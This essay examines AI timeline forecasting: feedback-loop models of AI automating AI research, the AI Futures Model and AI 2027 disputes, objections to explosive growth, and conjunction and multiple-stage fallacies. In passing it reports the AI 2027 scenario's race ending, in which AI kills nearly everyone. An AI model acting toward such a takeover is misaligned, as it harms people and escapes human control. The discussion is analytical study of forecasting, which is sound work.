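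They also doubt the equations. Economists devised this kind of model for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but the loop would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough AI researchers it predicts almost instant progress, even though experiments would still take time to run.

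A shortage of computing power changes the result most. The estimates of r describe periods when staff and computing power grew together, but in the loop only the supply of AI researchers grows. Suppose research effort follows a Cobb-Douglas function, equal to labor to the power one third times computing power to the power two thirds. Doubling labor alone then raises research effort by only 26%. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last, so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 3. With r = 2, the doublings take 12, 13.5 and 15 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6. None of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r exceeds 3. If labor can't replace experiments at all, research grows only as fast as computing power, and no value of r produces an explosion.

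Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the loop in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They think the evidence on returns suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, and that there may be ways around the shortage of computing power. In a summary of the paper, they note that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the computing power needed per experiment fell exactly as fast as software improved, the penalty would vanish and the table would apply again.

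Whether this works depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large systems. Researchers who must test each idea at the size of the largest current models benefit much less when a given experiment takes less computing power, because those models keep growing. Ho and Whitfill therefore want developers to run trials, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they achieve. Until someone runs such trials, r is too uncertain to show whether the loop would accelerate with hardware fixed.

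Equations can hide how little evidence supports them. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The objection applies to most models of this kind, including those that produce calendar dates.

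### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The loop alone gives no date, because it doesn't show how far AI is from doing the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a trend to estimate this. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model has three stages.

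The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters start from METR's time-horizon chart, guess which horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extend the trend to that point. They then adjust for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and staff, which would make the horizon grow more slowly. They also adjust for AI's help with research, which would speed it up, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last even without that help.

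The second stage adds research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends when AI matches the best human researchers and can do all the research. The third stage covers AI improving itself until it reaches superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities produces a range of dates.

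In the third stage, the group asks whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take less time than the last if only research taste improved, with no additional chips or coding ability. This is much like the question about r. With the group's middle values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, almost the same as in the row for r = 0.8. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the runs. In the group's earlier model, which accompanied its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which matches the row for r = 2. The group therefore moved from expecting acceleration from taste alone to thinking it somewhat less likely than not.

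The model's date for an Automated Coder depends mainly on the part taken from the trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings gave a date of 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last. If all doublings were equally hard, the date was 2034, or 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months. He was also unsure whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. The longer requirement adds about ten doublings, which take more than three years even at the faster rate.

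In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa tests how much of this detail is necessary. He counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that one of them, the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If AI does a share f of the research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. He assumed that f was between 25 and 50% in January 2026, which means a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times, and that f never quite reaches 100%.

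Kwa also left out accelerating time horizons and a separate role for research taste. In his model, AI still does 99% of AI research by about 2032 in the median case, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Much of this growth comes from more chips, which the fixed-hardware loop excludes. A forecaster can therefore doubt that software alone would cause an explosion and still expect AI to transform research within a decade.

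Kwa's dates depend mainly on two uncertain quantities: how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and how much effective compute must grow for AI's share of the tasks to rise from 50% to 73%. He put the second at anywhere from 4.5-fold to 67-fold. He would have liked to check the model against earlier years but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. This is a serious weakness of the argument, because the most important cause in the model has only just begun to operate and so can't be tested against past data as a trend can.

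### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

A pseudonymous computational physicist examined the AI 2027 timeline models in 2025 and concluded that their basic structure was hard to justify. The models forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning roughly an AI that does a company's programming many times faster and more cheaply than its best people. One model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it along two curves, which the forecasters weighted about equally. One curve was exponential, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

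The second curve has the formula

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction of 10%. The horizon becomes infinite when t = T₀/α, which is 45 months after the start. The critic pointed out that this date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

The forecasters disagreed about that requirement. Lifland set it at ten years of human work, and his coauthor set it at a month and a half. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long, but meeting it takes only eight more months on the accelerating curve, compared with 28 more on the exponential curve. Lowering the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would delay Lifland's date by another eight months. When a Reddit user tried that value in the group's own simulation, many runs still produced a superhuman coder within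 a few years. The forecast hardly changes with what AI can do today, so it is based on little information from the trend.

The 10% figure therefore mattered far more than the data, and the forecasters had treated it as certain. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The forecasters also cited METR's finding that horizons had recently grown faster, but many other curves fit that observation equally well. Another commenter said they had counted the faster growth twice, because the model already included a separate speedup from AI doing research, which could explain the growth without a change in difficulty.

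Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted some of its points. He removed one argument for acceleration that actually pointed the other way, and allowed for uncertainty in the 10%. He also defended the overall approach, arguing that any forecast covering all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that a published model, unlike a bare opinion, lets readers see and change them. He thought more careful work would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions about whether such AI was plausible by 2027. He answered the charge of double counting by saying that a change in difficulty and help from AI are different causes, so a model should include both.

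The critic was right about the curve. Lifland's defense shows why someone might publish such a model, but its inputs are still guesses, even if they are stated openly, and running it thousands of times adds no evidence about them. The AI Futures Project later found more errors. In its December 2025 update, it admitted that the earlier model had ignored diminishing returns to software research. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Correcting these errors moved the date about two years later. Together with smaller changes to the growth of chips and staff, the role of experiments and other estimates, the corrections moved the median case by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031.

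The group then shortened its forecasts again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder requires, and that different views about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different predictions. They kept the time-horizon method but added two others, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

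Their preferred method, based on uplift, can be checked by hand. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model's requirement of 32 would add only three and a half months, so the date depends much less on the requirement here than it did for time horizons.

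Most of the uncertainty now lies in the current uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but a METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. An uplift of 4 would bring the date forward by eight months, and 1.04 would push it back by 23 months. Better measurements could narrow this range, which makes uplift a more useful input than a guess about how the difficulty of year-long tasks changes.

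The August version also simulates training runs. A company that finds a better algorithm has to train a new model before it benefits, a delay the earlier version left out. According to the AI Futures Project, this made the takeoff after full automation somewhat slower. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of October 2070.

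All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This reason is fairly weak, because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his own values. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of this below 4%.

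### Thorstad's objection to explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the assumption that the loop will keep accelerating for long. He examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Such growth would be extraordinary, so he requires strong evidence for it and doesn't think its defenders have provided any. A short period of fast growth is not enough evidence. A well-known 1960 model of world population fit the preceding decades well and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth then slowed.

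Three of Thorstad's reasons correspond to parts of the simple model. First, ideas become harder to find. Drug developers got more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad attributes the decline to the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too. In the model, this lowers r.

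Second, one slow step can hold back the whole process. If nine tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the process runs only ten times as fast. Kwa uses the same formula. Factories, mines and power stations also take time to build, and chips are approaching physical limits.

Third, Thorstad questions whether intelligence grows in proportion to transistor counts or computing power. The number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This challenges the second equation, which assumes that software twice as good does research twice as fast.

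Thorstad finds that the best-known philosophical defenses do not answer these points. David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one comparison from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but still unable to design a computer. Nick Bostrom calculated AI's rate of improvement as the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and expected high effort and low difficulty. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's examples, such as training on larger collections of text, make some rapid improvement plausible but don't show that it would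 last.

The best reply is that the model already includes diminishing returns, and they do not by themselves stop the loop. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, roughly 21 times in all, because companies increased their research effort about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, which corresponds to an r of about 5, far above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. The chip industry had to pay for the additional effort, whereas in the feedback loop better AI supplies at least the labor.

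Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. A year later METR published its time horizons, which have grown exponentially, at about the same pace as training compute. Task length is arguably an arbitrary scale, but the same is true of the chess ratings he relies on.

The reply works less well against bottlenecks. Nobody has shown that AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips, and a loop that has to wait for factories could take years. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest against the last stage of the AI Futures Model, in which AI goes far beyond human ability, and weaker against a forecast that AI will soon take over most AI research. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

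### Forecasting tasks that AI cannot do at all

Some tasks have no useful trend to extrapolate, because every AI system so far scores close to zero on them. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that forecasters should reason about these tasks from first principles. He grants that extrapolation is often the better guide to the rate of progress once AI has some minimal competence at a task. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks someone who only extrapolates will greatly underestimate its effects.

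He supports this with past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon removed that restriction, because its systems learn from examples. Economists then described AI as a technology for making predictions, which fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not those that write text and draw pictures. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made a table of important AI abilities that did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

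Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile, which leaves 4.6% of all work. He then assumed a cost saving of around 15% on that share. Erdil considers this reasonable for a somewhat better language model. But the 20% describes what current systems can do, and that figure is likely to change more over ten years than any other in the calculation.

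His alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do these tasks. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations per second, so 30 years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. Developers had already used more than that in training, and for most tasks they had as much data as a person sees. He concluded that they were missing a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

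Evolution produced such an algorithm using at most about 10^45 operations, and AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumed that the number needed was equally likely to fall in any tenfold interval between the developers' total and 10^45. He expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 to 19 intervals and give a chance of up to 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model. The resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 was a minimum, because developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

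This reasoning shows that a score of zero today is weak evidence about the next decade, but it gives a much less precise date than a good trend does. The number depends on Erdil's assumption, made without data, that the probability is spread evenly over tenfold intervals. His historical examples are also weaker evidence against trend arguments than they seem. Frey and Osborne described what computers could do in 2013 and assumed that the limits would remain. They did not extend a measured curve that later broke. The examples are better evidence against treating today's list of abilities as permanent.

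### Predicting when the curve will bend

A forecaster who knows what drives a curve can say in advance when it should change direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered two explanations for the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. One was the expansion of reinforcement learning, in which case growth should soon slow. The other was that the horizon was approaching infinity, in which case growth should speed up further. The data fitted both. He leaned toward the first, but the slowdown has not appeared. The reinforcement learning explanation was still useful because it implied a prediction that could be proved wrong within a year.

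The feedback loop predicts an upward bend in the curve. In Kwa's formula, people work 1.33 times as fast when AI does 25% of research tasks as when it does none. They work twice as fast at 50%, four times as fast at 75%, and ten times as fast at 90%. A curve fitted while AI's share was small therefore shows almost none of the later effect. Someone who expects the bend should track both the curve and AI's share of research tasks.

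METR's simple model also gives a reason why the trend might bend downward around 2030. Kwa assumed that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 but only about twofold in 2030, and that growth in research staff falls from 100% a year to 10%. Suppose staff have a weight of one third in research, near the top of his range. For total research effort to keep growing at its earlier rate, AI would have to multiply each researcher's output about threefold in that year. If AI had been doing 50% of the tasks, for example, its share would need to rise to about 84%. If the share rises more slowly, software progress should slow in 2030, even if the curve has been straight until then.

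## How added detail changes what people believe

Every required detail that a forecaster adds to a story makes the whole story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, because one more thing has to come true. For any two events A and B, the chance that both happen can't exceed the chance that B happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The claim that AI will take over a laboratory's coding and then design its own successor can't be more probable than the claim that AI will design its own successor, because the first claim includes the second. Many listeners still find the longer version easier to believe, though others find it harder because it gives them more to object to.

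### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

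Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They had another group rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives people no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated a feminist bank teller as more probable than a bank teller. The fallacy was less common when the shorter statement included "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" (57%) and when students chose which statement to bet on (56%). Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale.

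Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly.

A causal link between details can also make a more detailed claim seem more probable, which matters more for forecasting. In one problem, researchers pick a man at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation. Only 23% thought it more likely that the suspect had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% among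 students whose version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely and would not have occurred to people unprompted.

They then tested forecasts for 1983 on 245 students and 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

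| Group | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Congress participants | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Congress participants | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

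Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded than to judge the chance that both would happen. The answer to the easier question is high, and this raises their estimate that both will happen.

Since each participant saw only one version, none of them gave contradictory answers. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that people who read about the invasion had learned of a cause that the others had missed, and could rationally give a higher number. On this view, the others' estimate of 0.14% was too low. Similarly, someone who has never considered that AI might do AI research may be right to raise their estimate after hearing how it would work. This defense doesn't apply to the Linda problem, because those students saw both statements side by side.

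The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins describes the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because when Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for the second group. Forecasts about AI are also difficult to express as frequencies because they concern a single future.

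### Listing the ways an event could happen

A forecaster can also add detail without adding anything else that must happen. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, concluded that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events. "Unpacking" a possibility into the ways it could happen raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

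Tversky and Koehler ruled out the possibility that people take the list as a hint from the experimenter. They asked each participant to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. That digit couldn't be a hint, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. The theory implies that people's estimates for an event and its opposite add up to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that.

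Unpacking and the conjunction fallacy both make a detailed claim more believable, but only the fallacy is always a mistake. The short and detailed descriptions of an accident should get the same probability, and the higher estimate may be more accurate if the short description brings too few causes to mind. The claim that AI will speed up research by writing code, by running experiments or in some other way lists alternatives, as the detailed description of an accident does. But the claim that AI will write the code, then run the experiments and then design the next system requires every step to happen, so it cannot be more probable than the claim that it will design the next system.

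### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock tested scenario consultants' claim that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. In exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he had political experts imagine different ways that Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economics site Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, as they should for a complete set of outcomes of which only one can happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

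Tetlock explains this by arguing that increasingly specific stories push other possibilities out of mind. In scenarios about Canada's future, for example, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Experts assign each scene a higher probability because it is vivid and plausible, but they don't lower the probability of Canada staying together to match.

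The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The effect was largest for specialists who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but hedgehogs were less affected here because they tend to dismiss odd possibilities.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a breakup seem likelier would have hurt accuracy, and the same exercise might have helped before an upheaval. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic still recommended using scenarios together with forecasting questions, since they thought scenarios were often too broad to act on and the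 questions too narrow.

### Steps that multiply and routes that add up

So far, added detail has made people believe a story more. It can also make them believe it less, because a critic can attack the story's weakest step, treat one wrong detail as refuting all of it, or multiply the probabilities of its steps to get a low overall probability.

Suppose a forecast requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the forecast will probably not come true even though every step is likely. Now suppose the same outcome can be reached by three independent routes, each with a 26% chance. The chance that all three fail is 0.74³, or about 40%, so the outcome has about a 60% chance. A critic could correctly call each route improbable and still be wrong to conclude that the outcome is improbable.

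The result depends on the numbers and on how the routes are connected.

| What has to happen | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Six steps at 80% each | 26% |
| Six steps at 90% each | 53% |
| Ten steps at 80% each | 11% |
| Any of three independent routes of six steps, all at 80% | 60% |
| Any of three such routes that have their first three steps in common | 45% |

Stories about AI are usually closer to the last row, because most of them depend on AI systems continuing to improve, and a halt in that improvement would block every route at once.

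A well-known misuse of multiplication is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to less than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning from there, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

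In *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's more likely mistake was to keep the chance of passing each of the last two stages at 50% even if Trump had passed the first four, which would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than he had looked at the start. Mistakes of this kind can be large. For example, if a jar holds marbles of a single color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance of drawing ten blue marbles in a row is one in three, because the first draw settles the rest. Someone who gave every draw a one-in-three chance and multiplied the ten together would get one in 59,049.

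Yudkowsky called this style of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. He blamed it on the failure to update on earlier stages and on people's reluctance to give any stage a very high probability. *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that if nobody will go above 90%, one can make any outcome look nearly impossible by dividing it into enough stages. He had earlier warned of the opposite mistake in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he told readers to count the details that their favorite futurists add to their predictions. He later noted that people who have learned this lesson may be especially easy to persuade with a long list of stages.

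Yudkowsky's advice was never to argue in stages at all, which goes too far. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

is a theorem, and it gives the right answer if each number really takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics would work, meaning the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had wanted it to work, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before doing the calculation, and would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He thought that going through the steps helps people avoid the overoptimism of planners.

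The objection that a story has too many steps is therefore sound against that story, provided that every step is necessary and the critic has estimated each step's probability given the earlier ones. To use the objection against the outcome, the critic also has to consider other routes to it. Yudkowsky explains in his reply why the product of the probabilities may be too low, but he does not show that the outcome is likely. Someone who rejects the 26% has to say which step should have a higher conditional probability, or identify another route to the same outcome. Raising every step to 90% would double the result, but they would have to justify each increase.

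Lists of routes can also mislead. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so a writer can make an outcome look probable by listing many unlikely routes to it. If Tversky and Koehler are right, readers will probably overestimate how likely those routes are once the writer has spelled them out.

### AI 2027 and its readers

The best-known detailed story about AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In mid-2025 the company's AI assistants are unreliable, but later systems speed up its research, and by June 2027 most of its human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States slows down and people keep control, while in the other it races China and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

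The group had no particular ending in mind. It wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and when it reached the end, it threw the draft away and started again. It wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome as well. The group drew ideas from about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted out the decisions of governments and companies, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo estimated that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

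Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a concrete story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They thought that describing the whole picture would make them notice questions they had missed, and that definite predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Kokotajlo told an interviewer about one exercise that raised possibilities the group had not thought of. Players had their AI systems design reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese governments could then check each other's leaders for plans to break a treaty, which made an agreement possible. An American president also used the detectors to test officials for loyalty, which set off a coup attempt.

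These reasons for writing a story hold even if the story is improbable. Kokotajlo called the chance of exactly these events "extremely small", though he expected broad similarities with what would happen. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios could be useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could badly mislead people who use them to judge how probable the outcome is.

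The title caused a separate misunderstanding. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and that its members' median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year (the mode) and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 9% to 2029, 7% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, so the forecaster could call a story "2027" while giving only a 25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year. The median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

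Many readers took the title as a simple prediction. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, knew that the group had published wide ranges, but still wrote that "they're predicting doomsday in ~2027". Even in the story, the killing comes three years later. He had a point about presentation, though. He imagined someone who claims to be very unsure when he will die, then names a Thursday in January 2073, down to the second. People would remember the exact time and forget the uncertainty. Kokotajlo agreed that some readers thought the group more confident than it was, but said most did not make this mistake.

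The interviewer, Jasmine Sun, summarized several other critics' objections to the form itself. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang thought the story hides how much people can still change and uses its authors' credentials to make disaster seem inevitable. Ben Recht thought such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. Kokotajlo's answer was to publish more stories, because readers who see many branches are less likely to mistake one for the future. His group held a contest for alternative scenarios, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Tetlock's results are a reason for caution about this approach, because his experts considered several branches and came to believe too strongly in all of them.

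Lunt also applied the multiplication argument to the 193 pages of supporting research, which he had not read in full. He distrusted them because he saw a long chain of reasoning in which each link adds uncertainty until the result is worthless. But many of those links are estimates of how long a stage will take, and durations are added, not multiplied. If a stage takes two years instead of four months, the story happens later, but the outcome isn't necessarily much less likely.

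### Rejecting a story and rejecting its mechanism

Lunt predicted that none of the "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in *AI 2027* would happen. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* had already made the comparison with films in 2024, when it criticized earlier writers, chiefly Nick Bostrom. It argued that stories of AI disaster, like films, have too few characters and depend on a single moment that changes everything. In the film *The Imitation Game*, Alan Turing and about six colleagues break the German codes after a sudden insight in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and they improved their methods over months.

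The essay accepts that AI can help to build better AI. It counts more than 30 places where Meta used its own language models to filter or produce training data for Llama 3.1, and concludes that self-improvement has already begun. But it argues that there will be no sudden jump when AI takes over from human programmers, because AI will already be doing most of the work by then. Meta also credited 736 people for Llama 3.1, compared with about 170 for Llama 2, so more help from AI had not meant fewer people. This objection concerns the speed and abruptness of the feedback loop, and would apply equally to a version of the argument without any plot.

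The objection that a story sounds like a film plot is much weaker when nothing else supports it. A story can be dramatic because a writer made it so, as Alexander did with *AI 2027*, and the drama is not evidence about the events it describes. Lunt made a better argument, that language models would soon stop improving because their design suits them to recall and simple logic but not to original thought. If that were true, the mechanism would fail in every story that relies on such models. Measurements since then, including the growth of time horizons to about a work week, are strong evidence against it.

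Some people who expect a catastrophe avoid these objections by not describing a specific scenario. A popular comparison is to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his moves but can predict that you will lose. The logic is sound because the prediction covers every possible game, not just one. However, we have a record of Carlsen's earlier games and no such record for superhuman AI systems. A listener who asks exactly how AI would defeat humanity is asking for evidence that the comparison doesn't provide.

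Writers have good reason to hesitate before describing a concrete pathway. When asked why so few people describe concretely how AI could cause a catastrophe, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said one reason was that "anything concrete is almost certainly wrong". He said that someone with the right background will find an obvious mistake in any detailed story written in a reasonable amount of time, and that authors fear others will use the mistake against their whole view. His answer supports part of the complaint that listeners discount concrete pathways, because an experienced researcher expected them to, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

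Christiano was speaking mainly about particular stories, rather than about thinking through particular questions. A story can be wrong in nearly all its details while the mechanism it illustrates is real. For example, *AI 2027* has J. D. Vance winning the 2028 presidential election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the group was very unsure even whether Vance would run. A Vance loss would not affect the scenario's argument about AI research.

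*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* makes this separation by dividing its complaints about the scenario into core disagreements and minor details. The minor details include a White House committee that forms and votes within a month, and a new AI model that produces polished video games too soon after its release. Changing either would leave the rest of the plot intact. A core disagreement concerns early 2026, when AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. The writer, who had worked in software development, thought that the way people work together holds companies back more than their tools do, so better tools would help less. This objection is about the strength of a link in the feedback loop, and it would matter just as much if the story had never mentioned OpenBrain or the committee.

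The same reader found it fairly plausible that human researchers would eventually have little to contribute, but expected this to happen decades later than June 2027. This reader accepts much of the story's mechanism but rejects its date. Changing the reader's mind would require evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, which a more vivid account of 2027 would not provide.

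## How people respond to statistics, causal explanations and growth curves

Psychologists compare kinds of evidence by giving similar readers the same claim with different support, then asking how far they accept it. In experiments comparing statistics with causal explanations, neither has been consistently more persuasive. Other experiments test how well people judge growth curves. The errors there are much larger, and nearly all are in the same direction.

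### A statistic against a set of causes

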